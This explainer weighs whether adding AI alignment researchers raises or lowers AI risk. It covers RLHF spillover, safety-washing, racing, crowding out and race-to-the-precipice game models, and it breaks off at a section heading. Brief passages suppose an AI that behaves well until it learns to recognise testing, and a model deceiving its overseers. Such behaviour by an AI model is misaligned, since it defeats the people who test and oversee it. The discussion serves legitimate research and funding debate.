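# Could Adding Alignment Researchers Increase AI Risk? What Experts Say and How Estimates Treat It

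## What it means for an added researcher to raise or lower AI risk

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much of it concerns systems more capable than today's, because many in the field fear that such a system, with the wrong aims, could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some specialists think that adding an alignment researcher can make such a catastrophe more likely, even though each addition would seem to make it slightly less likely or, at worst, change nothing.

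Suppose an AI company hires an engineer to make its language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, follow instructions more reliably. Two well-informed observers could disagree about whether this raises or lowers risk. One expects risk to fall because a model that does what people ask is less likely to do damage, and the methods may carry over to stronger models. The other expects risk to rise because a more obedient model sells better, the revenue pays for a more powerful successor, and the public worries less than it should. They can agree on the engineer's ability and even on what she will achieve, but still disagree about how other people will respond to her work.

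Experts have said both that safety work can lower AI risk and that it can raise it. They were answering a related question about jobs that advance capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, as distinct from whether they do what people intend. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects eleven replies from the 22 people the careers charity asked whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to such jobs. One expert pointed out that aligning a language model makes it more useful, so the work can count as capabilities work, but still thought it should directly reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Another, who generally favoured taking such jobs, warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides evidence of a later problem or encourages a company to release a model that was otherwise too risky.

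The usual definitions of AI safety research do not settle whether an added researcher raises or lowers risk, because they define the work by its purpose. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Similarly, a drug trial is medical research whether the drug cures people, does nothing or poisons them. An alignment researcher could therefore fit the definition and still raise risk.

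### The marginal effect and its sign

The marginal effect of a researcher is the probability of an AI catastrophe without that researcher minus the probability with them, when the rest of the field stays as it stands. If R(n) is the probability of catastrophe with n researchers at work, then

marginal effect = R(n) − R(n + 1).

A researcher's marginal effect is positive if they lower the probability of existential catastrophe and negative if they raise it. Since one person can shift that probability only slightly, a convenient unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change, which comes from informal estimates of what a career in AI safety achieves. If a new researcher takes the risk from 20 per cent to 19.999 per cent, the marginal effect is +10 microdooms; if the risk rises to 20.001 per cent instead, the effect is −10. With about eight billion people alive, each microdoom of extinction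 risk amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, caused or averted.

The effect of hiring our engineer depends on what would have happened without the hire. If she would have written software for hospitals, the comparison is simple. If she would have joined the same company's capabilities team, the hire also takes a worker away from capabilities, so the same safety work gets a different score. If the company would have hired another alignment researcher, the field gains whatever that person goes on to do instead, which may have little to do with the post. Two experts who assume different alternatives without saying so will give different numbers and believe that they disagree about alignment.

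Nobody can measure the marginal effect directly, because the world runs only once and a shift of ten microdooms would leave no trace in any record. The alternatives are argument, evidence about parts of the causal chain, and elicitation, which is a structured procedure for getting numerical or ranked judgments from experts. The wording of elicitation questions matters a great deal. Experts asked "By how much would one more researcher reduce the risk?" are prompted to answer zero or more, so those who expect harm have no way to report it. An estimate is zero-floored if it rests on such a question or on a formula with the same limitation. To find out whether experts expect harm, the interviewer has to accept signed answers, which can be negative.

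### Useless, second-best and harmful

People who advise against taking a safety job may mean quite different things, and a real hire shows how easy these are to confuse. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to help design the document that sets out Claude's character and rules of conduct. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) goes through the objections to his move.

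One objection was that the work might not matter, because most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would change little. Carlsmith gave this some weight and still thought the work worth trying. If the objection is right, his marginal effect is about zero. He also wrote that much of his uncertainty concerned opportunity cost, which compares the job with more valuable work he might do elsewhere. Suppose the work at Anthropic were worth +10 microdooms and some other job +30. Choosing Anthropic would then be a mistake that forgoes 20 microdooms, but the marginal effect of the work would still be +10, and the world would be safer than if he had retired.

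Other objections were about harm. Someone well known for worrying about AI might, by joining, signal more approval of the company than he feels and lead people to trust it more than they should. Another objection was that Anthropic as a whole makes things worse by speeding up AI development and intensifying competition. If such harms outweigh the good he does, his marginal effect is negative, and retiring would have been better.

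Useless, second-best and harmful work call for different practical advice. Useless work wastes a salary and some years, which a funder with plenty of money might accept. Second-best work is still worth funding if the better job is already taken or the person would be bad at it. Harmful work is worth stopping even when it is free. Someone could say "I wouldn't take that job" about any of the three, so an interviewer who hears it learns almost nothing about whether they think the work raises or lowers AI risk.

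An expert may also be unsure whether an added researcher raises or lowers risk. One respondent to 80,000 Hours saw considerations of comparable size on both sides of the question about capabilities jobs and concluded that nobody should be confident of any particular answer. For a safety hire, such uncertainty might mean even odds of +40 and −40 microdooms. The average is zero, which is also the estimate of someone certain that the work does nothing. A survey that records only best guesses would therefore record the same answer for both people, even though only the unsure expert has good reason to look for evidence before the hire goes ahead.

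### How large the field is

An added researcher would join a field that had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. In 2025, roughly 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy.

These figures come from a list of organisations with a rough headcount for each. They leave out academics and company staff who work on safety without using the label, and include some people who mostly do other things. A member of one research centre put its technical staff at 18, while the list had 10. Someone at another centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

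How a count treats the large AI companies makes a bigger difference. The list has 85 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Arb Research estimate that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" do what they call iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting it in response to its outputs. Teams preparing commercial models for release do most of this work. Our two observers would disagree about whether these people are alignment researchers, since the engineer in the example would be one of them. Safety teams are a small part of these companies by any count. Arb Research put them at under 5 per cent of staff at the highest of five large developers and under 1 per cent at the lowest.

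The best available figure for the number of people working on AI safety under that name is 1,100. It dates from 2025, and the field has probably grown since. According to one estimate from spring 2026, training fellowships will turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 people that year, about twice the size of the 2025 field, though not all of them will find or want a job in AI safety.

### The field and the next entrant

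An expert can believe that alignment research has done a great deal of good and that the next person to join will do more harm than good. Both can be true if each added researcher does less good than the one before, while the harm each one does stays more constant.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each doubling of the field, starting from a single researcher, lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The first few researchers then lower risk far more than later ones, and at 1,100 researchers the next one lowers it by about 13 microdooms. Suppose also that every researcher raises risk by 20 microdooms as a side effect, for example because some results help companies build stronger systems sooner.

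| Researchers in the field | Good done by the next one (microdooms) | Damage done by the next one (microdooms) | Marginal effect (microdooms) | Risk reduction from the whole field (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 20 | +124 | 6.4 |
| 720 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 1,100 | 13 | 20 | −7 | 7.9 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 20 | −13 | 7.0 |

At 1,100 researchers, the field has cut the risk by almost eight percentage points, an average of about 72 microdooms per researcher, but the next entrant still raises it. A second expert might accept everything in the example except the size of the side effect, which she puts at 10 microdooms. The two experts then differ little on the field as a whole, which she credits with a cut of nine points and the first expert with eight. But their modest disagreement about side effects changes the sign for the next entrant, who lowers the risk by 3 microdooms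 in her estimate and raises it by 7 in the first expert's.

The real curves could have other shapes. A field may need a certain size before it can support organisations that do what scattered individuals cannot, in which case the next researcher could be worth more than the average one. Or most of the damage may have already happened. If early warnings about powerful AI mainly got people excited about building it, a new researcher adds little to that damage. In either case, the field's record so far is weak evidence about the effect of adding another researcher.

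A person who joins a company can likewise have a different effect from the company itself. Carlsmith judged Anthropic to be good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would like. But he did not think his decision to join depended on this. He knows people concerned with safety who work at institutions much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks it's good that they work there.

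MATS, which trains aspiring alignment researchers, has responded to critics who say that such programmes produce more people than there are jobs, encourage talent that ends up advancing capabilities, and lower the quality of thinking by bringing in too many naive or deferential recruits. MATS regards these concerns as real and important. Of these, only the concern about capabilities is clearly a claim of harm. A trainee who finds no job in the field and returns to an old career has almost no marginal effect, unless senior researchers gave up valuable time to teach them, which is a real possibility because experienced mentors are scarce.

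An expert's answer also depends on which entrant they have in mind. The effect of a random entrant is an average over everyone who might join, and a few extreme cases can dominate it. Suppose that, of a hundred newcomers, 95 each lower the risk by one microdoom and the other five each raise it by 40, perhaps by publishing a method that speeds up AI development. Together they raise the risk by 105 microdooms. The typical newcomer therefore lowers the risk, but adding one at random raises it by about one microdoom in expectation. Similarly, a few exceptional people can make the average effect beneficial even if everyone else who joins contributes nothing.

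Experts have more information when they judge a named person or research programme than when they judge a random entrant. One of the experts who wrote to 80,000 Hours singled out amplification, a family of methods in which people use AI systems to help them supervise other AI systems. This expert considered it closely tied to capabilities but still worth pursuing on balance, "though without high confidence". That judgment is weak evidence about a random entrant unless one also knows how many entrants will work on amplification. Conversely, an expert who thinks a random entrant does harm may still welcome a particular person they know into the field.

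### What counts as one researcher now

AI systems now do part of the research. Arb Research's table of the share of each company's staff working on safety carries the note "Not counting the AIs". Their review also lists a dozen outputs from work that uses existing models to improve and align later ones, and mentions a Google DeepMind team for automated alignment research. Qureshi reports that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours urges people to take seriously the possibility that AI research and development will be automated within a few years. Todd bases this on conversations with researchers at the leading companies, who are well placed to know but also have a stake in the answer.

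AI agents make headcounts harder to interpret. A researcher who directs a group of agents may do the work of several people, which enlarges her effect whether she raises or lowers risk. A beginner whose tasks an agent can already do may add very little. Where computing power to run the agents is scarce, an extra person may only spread the same supply across more people. An expert who estimated the effect of one added researcher in 2022 could therefore give a very different estimate in 2026 without having changed her mind about alignment.

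## The arguments that added researchers could do harm, and the replies

Critics of the field have proposed several ways an added researcher could raise AI risk. Schmied (2026) found no good list for the field as a whole and set out eight in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*. Some concern lawmakers and campaigners, who might pass bad regulation or turn AI into a partisan issue. Others depend on contested moral views, such as the view that future AI systems might suffer under the controls people place on them. Schmied doesn't think the field has done net harm so far, but tentatively puts the chance that it has done net good at only about 60 per cent.

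Five arguments apply directly to someone who takes up alignment research. Her methods may make AI systems more capable, help a risky system get released, make a company look safer than it is, strengthen the companies competing to build powerful AI, or crowd out better work. These arguments rest on different assumptions and apply to different researchers, so an expert can accept one and reject the rest.

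### Safety methods that make AI systems more useful

The best-known example of capability spillover, or progress in capabilities that results from safety work, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Alignment researchers worked on RLHF as a first step towards AI systems that do what people want, but it also improves the product. As with our engineer's chatbot, the revenue can pay for a stronger system, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe.

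Spillover can also be purely technical. A system that learns what people value by studying examples may need a good model of human psychology, which would help it with many other tasks, including deceiving people. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims more generally that safety and alignment advances "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning they bring forward the arrival of very powerful AI. One of its examples is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because developers who understand their models can improve them faster. Another is truthfulness, because someone building a dangerous AI system can put questions to a truthful one and rely on the answers. *What just happened?* claims that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the last decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost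 most of its meaning as a result.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks critics exaggerate the harm. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes his argument to dispute it. He expects safety research to contribute only a small part of total capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed things up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less than the one before. A rough estimate from the same debate is that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. Even an extra tenth working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only 3 per cent, since progress also depends on computing power. These are guesses, and they don't settle whether adding researchers raises or lowers risk, because one researcher's share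 of the safety gained is also tiny.

Defenders of RLHF therefore also argue about the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. They say that a researcher who avoided all work that makes AI systems more useful would have to give up many of the methods developers might adopt, and would gain only a short delay. They prefer work that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities to work that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities. Christiano compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

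Leaving RLHF alone may also delay dangerous systems by less than it seems, because it can leave an overhang, meaning an ability that existing systems have but nobody has yet drawn out. Christiano argued that people would then underestimate AI for longer and catch up abruptly. One commenter gave an example in which a burst of progress makes AI look a year more advanced today but brings dangerous systems forward by only half a year. The world loses a year of the early period and gains half a year of the late one, when researchers can study systems that come close to being dangerous. If researchers achieve twice as much per year in the late period, the gain equals the loss. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the commenter still thought that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since around GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

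*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that small boosts to AI capabilities compound. Its example is a discovery that draws an extra $2 billion of investment into capabilities and so, at 20 per cent growth a year, adds far more than $2 billion after ten years. A critic in the discussion answered that compounding makes no difference if the whole field grows exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that total investment starts at $100 billion and also grows at 20 per cent a year. After ten years the extra $2 billion has become about $12 billion, but the total has passed $600 billion. The discovery puts the field about 40 days ahead of schedule at the start, and that lead is the same ten years later. It would widen only if the discovery also raised the field's growth rate, for instance by persuading investors to increase their spending faster each year.

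Other safety researchers accept that spillover matters and conclude that people should measure it and choose topics with little of it. In image recognition, for example, models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, which are inputs unlike anything in their training. A researcher could therefore report progress on anomaly detection merely because she had built a better classifier. A method improves safety relative to capabilities only if it detects more anomalies at the same level of classification accuracy. Truthfulness likewise involves having accurate beliefs, stating them with the right confidence, and reporting them honestly, and only accuracy is clearly a capability. Supporters of this approach admit that safer systems are easier to sell, so even a pure safety gain might bring the danger forward a little, but they consider this effect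 very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They add that the same reasoning would rule out any public discussion of AI risk, since that also draws attention and money to AI.

A third group would deliberately seek some spillover into capabilities. They argue that companies will build stronger systems whatever alignment researchers do, so a safety method that reduces performance may go unused. One that improves performance will spread even to companies that don't care about safety, as RLHF did. Critics answered that a method can make current models more useful and better behaved without making a safe superhuman system any easier to build relative to a dangerous one.

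The argument therefore depends on how much safety is gained relative to the time lost. It applies mainly to people who improve the behaviour of current models, and it is weaker if someone else would have found the same method within months. It barely applies to a mathematician who studies idealised agents far removed from any product.

### Safety work that gets a risky system released

Safety work can also raise risk without improving capabilities. Suppose a company will release a new system only if it estimates the chance of a catastrophe at below 5 per cent. It estimates 8 per cent for its latest system, so it holds the system back. An alignment researcher then reduces the risk to 4 per cent, and the company releases the system. The risk from the system has halved, but the release exposes the world to a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe that it would otherwise have avoided. One of the experts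 who wrote to 80,000 Hours warned of this kind of case, in which a pure gain in safety could encourage a release.

A company might accept such odds because its owners collect much of the profit from a release, while most of the loss if humanity dies out falls on other people, including the generations who would never be born. Owners who care only about their own prospects will therefore tolerate more risk than someone who cares about everyone's, even if the owners estimate the risk correctly.

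The example assumes that the company would not have released the system without the researcher's work. If a rival was about to release a similar system with an 8 per cent risk, or if the company would have released its own within a year anyway, the researcher has halved the risk. An expert who expects companies to hold back dangerous systems therefore has more reason to fear safety research than one who expects companies to release them anyway.

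Developers can also be wrong about the risk. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gives the example of a robot that can clean houses as well as a person. Nobody will let it into their home until its makers can teach it what people want from a cleaner. Garfinkel sees this as good news, since businesses have a strong incentive to solve alignment problems and can't deploy the more capable robot until they do. A pessimist might accept all of this but worry that the makers will find a shallow fix that works for cleaning robots, use the sales to fund a much more capable system, and then see the fix fail in that system, where failure could do more harm.

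Which of these two readings is right depends on how AI systems fail. If failures grow gradually with capability, developers will notice problems early and each improvement in safety will reduce the harm. But if a system can behave well until it passes some point, such as learning to recognise when it is being tested, then safety work on weaker systems prevents the small accidents that would have made people cautious without preventing the large one. Safety research looks worst if alignment is very hard, the people in charge don't know this, and systems are either safe or unsafe, with no degrees in between. One more researcher would then hardly raise the chance of a real solution but could noticeably raise the chance that somebody releases a system without one.

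Christiano has answered the related complaint that RLHF covers up problems. He doubts that superficial failures push anyone to find deep solutions. He argues that a company that runs into a problem RLHF can fix will use RLHF or a cruder patch at that point, so withholding the method doesn't preserve the failure as a warning. Researchers who want to see the failures can also still train models without RLHF. This reply seems good where a patch is easy to find, as with RLHF. It is weaker for a method that takes years of specialised work, because the company may then have no patch to use.

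The argument about spillover applies only weakly to theorists, but this one may apply more strongly to them than to researchers who study existing products. A company has good reason to pay for research on the faults of its own products, so a volunteer who does this work changes little, for better or worse. General theory helps a company's rivals as much as the company itself, so few companies will pay for it. If such a theory supplied the missing step that made a nearly safe system profitable, the theorist would have had a large effect on the decision to release the system.

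### Work that makes companies look safer

Safety-washing means presenting products, research or companies as safer than they are by pointing to safety work. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic people for capabilities research, lobby politicians and market to consumers. Ellen says companies do this by, for example, promising to use AI to align AI and producing pretty visualisations of a model's internals. Geoffrey Miller, in a comment on Schmied's list, called safety-washing the most significant danger on it. In his view, companies such as Anthropic recruit naive young effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, for safety work that is little more than "corporate virtue-signaling".

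Alignment research can falsely reassure people even if nobody lies. A minister may read a sound paper about a small problem and conclude that scientists have the larger one under control. The research does harm if it raises perceived safety more than actual safety and people then take risks they would otherwise have refused. Some critics believe that the main effect of entire safety teams at AI companies is to provide this kind of reassurance.

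Some researchers accept that the conclusion follows from the premise but doubt the premise. Methods for monitoring and restraining untrustworthy AI systems may work. Rough alignment techniques may hold long enough for AI systems to take over the crucial safety research. Safety staff can also improve a company's conduct in ways unrelated to their papers. Other researchers object to the form of the argument, because worry about a "false sense of security" could justify cutting almost any safety measure. Safety engineers in any industry don't accept that worry as a reason to stop making things safer.

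Even if a safety team lends its company undeserved credibility, one more member may add little. Most of the reassurance would come from the first few hires, since a company can advertise a team of 40 about as well as a team of 41. The next hire would therefore do much less of this harm than the average one. The exception is a researcher who is well known to outsiders, which is why Carlsmith had to consider what signal he would send by joining Anthropic.

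A commenter on Ellen's post made a similar point about replacement. If a careful person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less motivated takes it, and the safety-washing continues slightly less effectively. Ellen replied that this treats the choice as one individual's. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations openly stopped recommending jobs at these companies, a whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain on safety. Both could be right, since one person's refusal may do nothing, or even a little harm, while a joint refusal does good. Experts' answers about adding one researcher therefore don't show what they think of a boycott.

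Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, as saying that alignment research will shape policy through what it finds and how tractable it makes the problem look. Regulators have more reason to act if a researcher catches a model deceiving its overseers, and less if a researcher reports an easy fix. The safety-washing argument therefore holds only if the audience was ready to act more cautiously and the research, on balance, made them less willing to do so. It applies to anyone whose results a company can show off, including people at universities and charities, but most strongly to the company's own staff.

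### Strengthening the competitors

Racing means that developers cut care or time because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Some critics hold the AI safety community partly responsible for it. People worried about AI have joined the leading companies and lent them respectability, and Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed to varying extents to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *What just happened?*, alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

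Ellen gives four reasons why a technical safety researcher does harm in expectation by working at one of these three companies:

- Safety researchers cannot catch up. Other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and no general method for containing them can keep pace.
- Safety and capabilities are entangled. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can inspire other people to build them.
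- Companies change under competitive pressure. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do more commercial research, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers can order a safety researcher onto work she never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues make it hard to keep one's bearings.
- Safety work provides material for safety-washing.

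If the first reason is right and no method can keep pace, safety research at these companies has a marginal effect of about zero, so the argument that it does harm depends on the other three reasons. Ellen's evidence for those is mostly about what the companies have done, and less about what difference one employee makes. Ellen had also heard second-hand that Google managers were pushing safety researchers towards product work, but could not confirm it.

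A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied under the post that the organisation disagrees and thinks a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers. A commenter gave a fuller defence, arguing that the companies may well build superintelligence with or without careful people, so it is better that careful people work there. The commenter added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, and that a few persuasive colleagues who take the danger seriously can shift everybody else. A worried engineer might even have more influence than a worried safety specialist, the commenter thought, because managers can dismiss the specialist's worry as part of the job.

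This defence depends on somebody else filling the post, which also limits the good that the newcomer can claim. If her replacement would have done the research equally well, she deserves neither credit for its benefits nor blame for its spillover. Her own effect comes only from differences in skill and conviction between her and her replacement, and Ellen argues that competitive pressure wears conviction away.

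People with experience of these companies disagree about how strong that pressure is. In the discussion of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a researcher who had worked on DeepMind's alignment team reported feeling little incentive to advance capabilities there. To this researcher, discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity and social pressure from peers to stick to safety seemed stronger forces for many alignment researchers. Someone who had joined OpenAI found the pull toward capabilities work quite real, because that work is easier to get funded and carries more prestige. Both chose to work at such companies, so they are hardly neutral. They can best report their own motives, but much of Ellen's case concerns what managers do with employees' work, whatever the employees' motives are.

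In another version of the racing argument, safety research could increase risk even if no researcher joins an AI company. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe) starts from four premises. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster. Cautious companies, which keep to higher safety standards, improve it more slowly. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Without a strong push for regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend. Each new safeguard then slows the cautious companies, investors move their money to the faster ones, and AI systems that help build their own successors widen the gap until a reckless company leads. If regulation is weak, strong safety research would therefore be worse than weak research. The paper proposes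 spending much more on lobbying and policy, if possible without cutting research.

The post itself lists ways this could be wrong. Even the worst companies may adopt some of the safeguards. Investors and business customers may prefer a developer that avoids public failures, and a careless developer may lose time repairing the damage after one. Schmied left the slowing of safety-minded developers off the main list in June 2026, partly because Anthropic had taken the lead. The post uses the same company to illustrate the disadvantage, since the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. Anthropic's lead doesn't refute the argument, because a company at a disadvantage can still lead for a while, but the disadvantage has evidently not been decisive so far.

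The handicap argument also conflicts with the spillover argument. Careless companies will adopt any safety method that makes companies stronger, so nobody falls behind, and a method that slows companies down doesn't bring in the revenue that pays for the next model. Each argument can be true of some methods, since teaching a chatbot to follow instructions pays for itself while months of testing before a release cost money. But a critic who makes both arguments against the same work is probably wrong about one of them. The handicap argument mainly concerns researchers who propose expensive safeguards, many of whom have never worked for an AI company.

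### Crowding out harder problems

Some alignment researchers believe that the methods used on today's chatbots will fail on systems far more capable than people, and that the field should work on that harder problem instead. They may regret that our engineer was hired even if they expect no spillover from her work. In most cases, though, their objection is that she could be doing more useful work, and what she does still leaves the world safer than if she had stayed out of the field.

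Crowding out does harm when a new researcher takes a grant, computing power or a senior researcher's time that others would have used better. Suppose her work lowers risk by five microdooms, but a funder pays for it by not renewing the grant of a theorist whose work would have lowered risk by 12. Hiring her then raises risk by seven. If the funder has money for both, hiring her lowers risk by five. Whether hiring her raises or lowers risk can therefore change from year to year with the funder's budget, and an expert who knows the research well but not the budget may get it wrong.

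Added researchers can also do harm less directly. Newcomers copy the kind of work that gets people hired, and if nearly everyone in the field adjusts chatbots, researchers might forget that the field once had a harder problem. Some critics complain that RLHF weakened what should have been a firm consensus that such methods cannot work. Schmied lists a related concern, that a bigger and more professional field could lose some of its integrity and reason less carefully.

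A milder criticism is that much research by people who fear extinction (testing models, simulating attacks on them, monitoring their behaviour) ends up being work that a company's own safety team would do anyway. On this view, the work is good for society, but funders who want to prevent extinction should not pay for it as though it did that. This is a claim about opportunity cost, not harm, so an interviewer should not record it as a negative effect.

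Christiano replies that the easier problems lead to the harder ones. He thinks it is hard to work productively on the more difficult parts of alignment before anyone has implemented a basic solution. Few people care about a subtle failure predicted for a method nobody has built, and building the method shows whether the failure occurs. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes, reuse many of the same components. But Christiano conceded that if the whole approach is impractical, most of these benefits aren't real, which would be a powerful argument against RLHF.

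The claim of harm therefore holds only if money or attention is limited and the displaced work would have made progress. Critics of chatbot research tend to focus on the first condition, although the second is at least as uncertain. If theorists would have made no progress, the field loses nothing when their grants go to someone else. The argument is mostly about people who work on current models, especially those paid by charitable funders, since a company would rarely have spent the same money on a theorist.

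### Disagreement over whose work does harm

Someone who roughly estimated the value of an hour of AI safety work expected some people's work to be net negative, but added that everyone seemed to disagree about whose. Researchers disagree about interpretability, for example. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* lists it among the kinds of research that speed up development. Another safety researcher considered the field reliably beneficial and could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of it. A third expected it to eventually inspire better model designs. The first two views may be compatible, since understanding a model might help engineers work faster even if no single finding measurably improves a test score.

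People also disagree about theoretical work. One critic believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise, and would have preferred researchers to spend more time on theory. But the argument about release decisions suggests that a relevant theory could do more damage than any amount of practical work, because companies would not have produced it themselves. Another observer thinks researchers' motives matter more than their topics. This person isn't much worried about safety researchers who pursue their own ideas, and worries more about those who try to win prestige with the leading companies by making their ideas work.

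Two experts can therefore both say that a randomly chosen new researcher lowers risk slightly, yet disagree completely about which researchers should stop. A survey that asked only about the randomly chosen new researcher would record them as agreeing. The disagreement also makes it hard for a funder who believes that a tenth of the field does harm to decide whom to stop funding, because each adviser may name a different tenth.

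Safety researchers may cause harm in ways unrelated to their research. Karnofsky, whom Schmied quotes, mentions people who do great safety work but annoy the wrong person at the wrong time. He is excited to work on AI safety and thinks it is a great cause, but he puts the odds that his efforts do good close to even.

An expert who cannot tell whether safety research does good might still want it to continue, on the grounds that a research programme is much easier to stop than to start. One reply was that the opposite is often true, because it can be very hard to stop people once they are paid to do something, especially if only specialists can judge what the work is worth. The person who made the original argument agreed that this was reasonable.

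## Formal models in which safety work raises risk

Arguments about spillover often come down to how much of it is too much, and a simple formula can answer that. Suppose the probability of catastrophe falls as the world's stock of safety work, S, grows and rises as its stock of capabilities work, C, grows. A new researcher adds s units of safety work and, as a side effect, c units of capabilities work. If one more unit of safety work lowers risk by b microdooms and one more unit of capabilities work raises it by h, then

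change in risk = (h × c) − (b × s),

and she raises risk only if

c / s > b / h.

### The break-even spillover ratio

The break-even spillover ratio is b/h. A unit of work in either field is what a typical full-time researcher there achieves in a year. If a unit of safety work averts 10 microdooms and a unit of capabilities work adds 1, the ratio is 10. An engineer who produces one unit of safety work and four of capabilities work then lowers risk by 6 microdooms, but would raise it by 2 if the capabilities work came to 12 units. Few people working on something else speed up capabilities as much as ten full-time capabilities researchers do, though the inventor of a method that every company adopts might.

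The break-even ratio depends on the relative size of the two fields, because each extra person usually adds less than the one before. Suppose that each doubling of the safety field lowers risk by as much as each doubling of the capabilities field raises it. Then b is proportional to 1/S and h to 1/C, so the ratio is C/S. If the capabilities field is ten times as large as the safety field, the ratio is 10. It falls to 5 if only the safety field doubles, and stays at 10 if both do. On these assumptions, the safety field's growth from 400 to 1,100 people between 2022 and 2025 would by itself have cut the ratio by almost two-thirds. The capabilities field surely grew too, so the real fall would have been smaller.

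Pessimism about alignment also lowers the ratio. An expert who thinks a unit of safety work averts only half a microdoom, with h still at 1, will oppose hiring anyone who produces more than half a unit of capabilities per unit of safety. Two experts can agree about a researcher's capabilities spillover but disagree about whether to hire her because one thinks alignment is harder.

The value of h may also be smaller than it looks, or even negative. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable developer in a hurry that must trade safety against usefulness. If each gain in usefulness matters less to the developer than the last, capability research lets it give up more usefulness for safety. This argument won't persuade anyone who expects the developer to use the gain to move faster.

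### When developers respond to safety

The break-even formula holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, but people may take more risk once an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose a company deploys ten new systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 9.6 per cent. A researcher finds a method that halves the risk of each system, and the company responds by deploying 30. The total risk is now 14 per cent, even though the researcher has produced no spillover. If the company had deployed fewer than 20 systems, the method would have lowered the total risk.

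A simple case of this is a company with a fixed limit on acceptable risk, like the one in the earlier example that held back its system when the risk was 8 per cent. In race models, the risk a developer accepts also depends on its rivals.

### Knowing how strong the rivals are

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's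 success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own level of safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster in their model is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time, so cutting corners exposes it to much more danger for a small gain in its chance of winning. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting corners, because it would rarely win anyway. When every team knows everything, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 over the second team, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

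In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, but more knowledge doesn't always raise it. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent when neither team knows either capability, 78 per cent when each team knows only its own and 67 per cent when each team knows both.

This knowledge is about who is good at building AI, and alignment researchers mostly study something else. Their work is more like a method that reduces how much precautions lower a team's score. If each unit of safety lowers the score by half as much, the effect is the same as doubling µ. In the first example, the risk then falls from 33 to 8 per cent when teams know their own capability and from 42 to 23 per cent when they know everyone's. So in this model, such a method lowers risk even after every team has adjusted to it.

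In this model, a researcher could still do harm by publishing accurate comparisons of the competing teams or by helping to found a new team. With full information, adding a third team raises the risk in the first example from 42 to 53 per cent.

### A slightly safer technology

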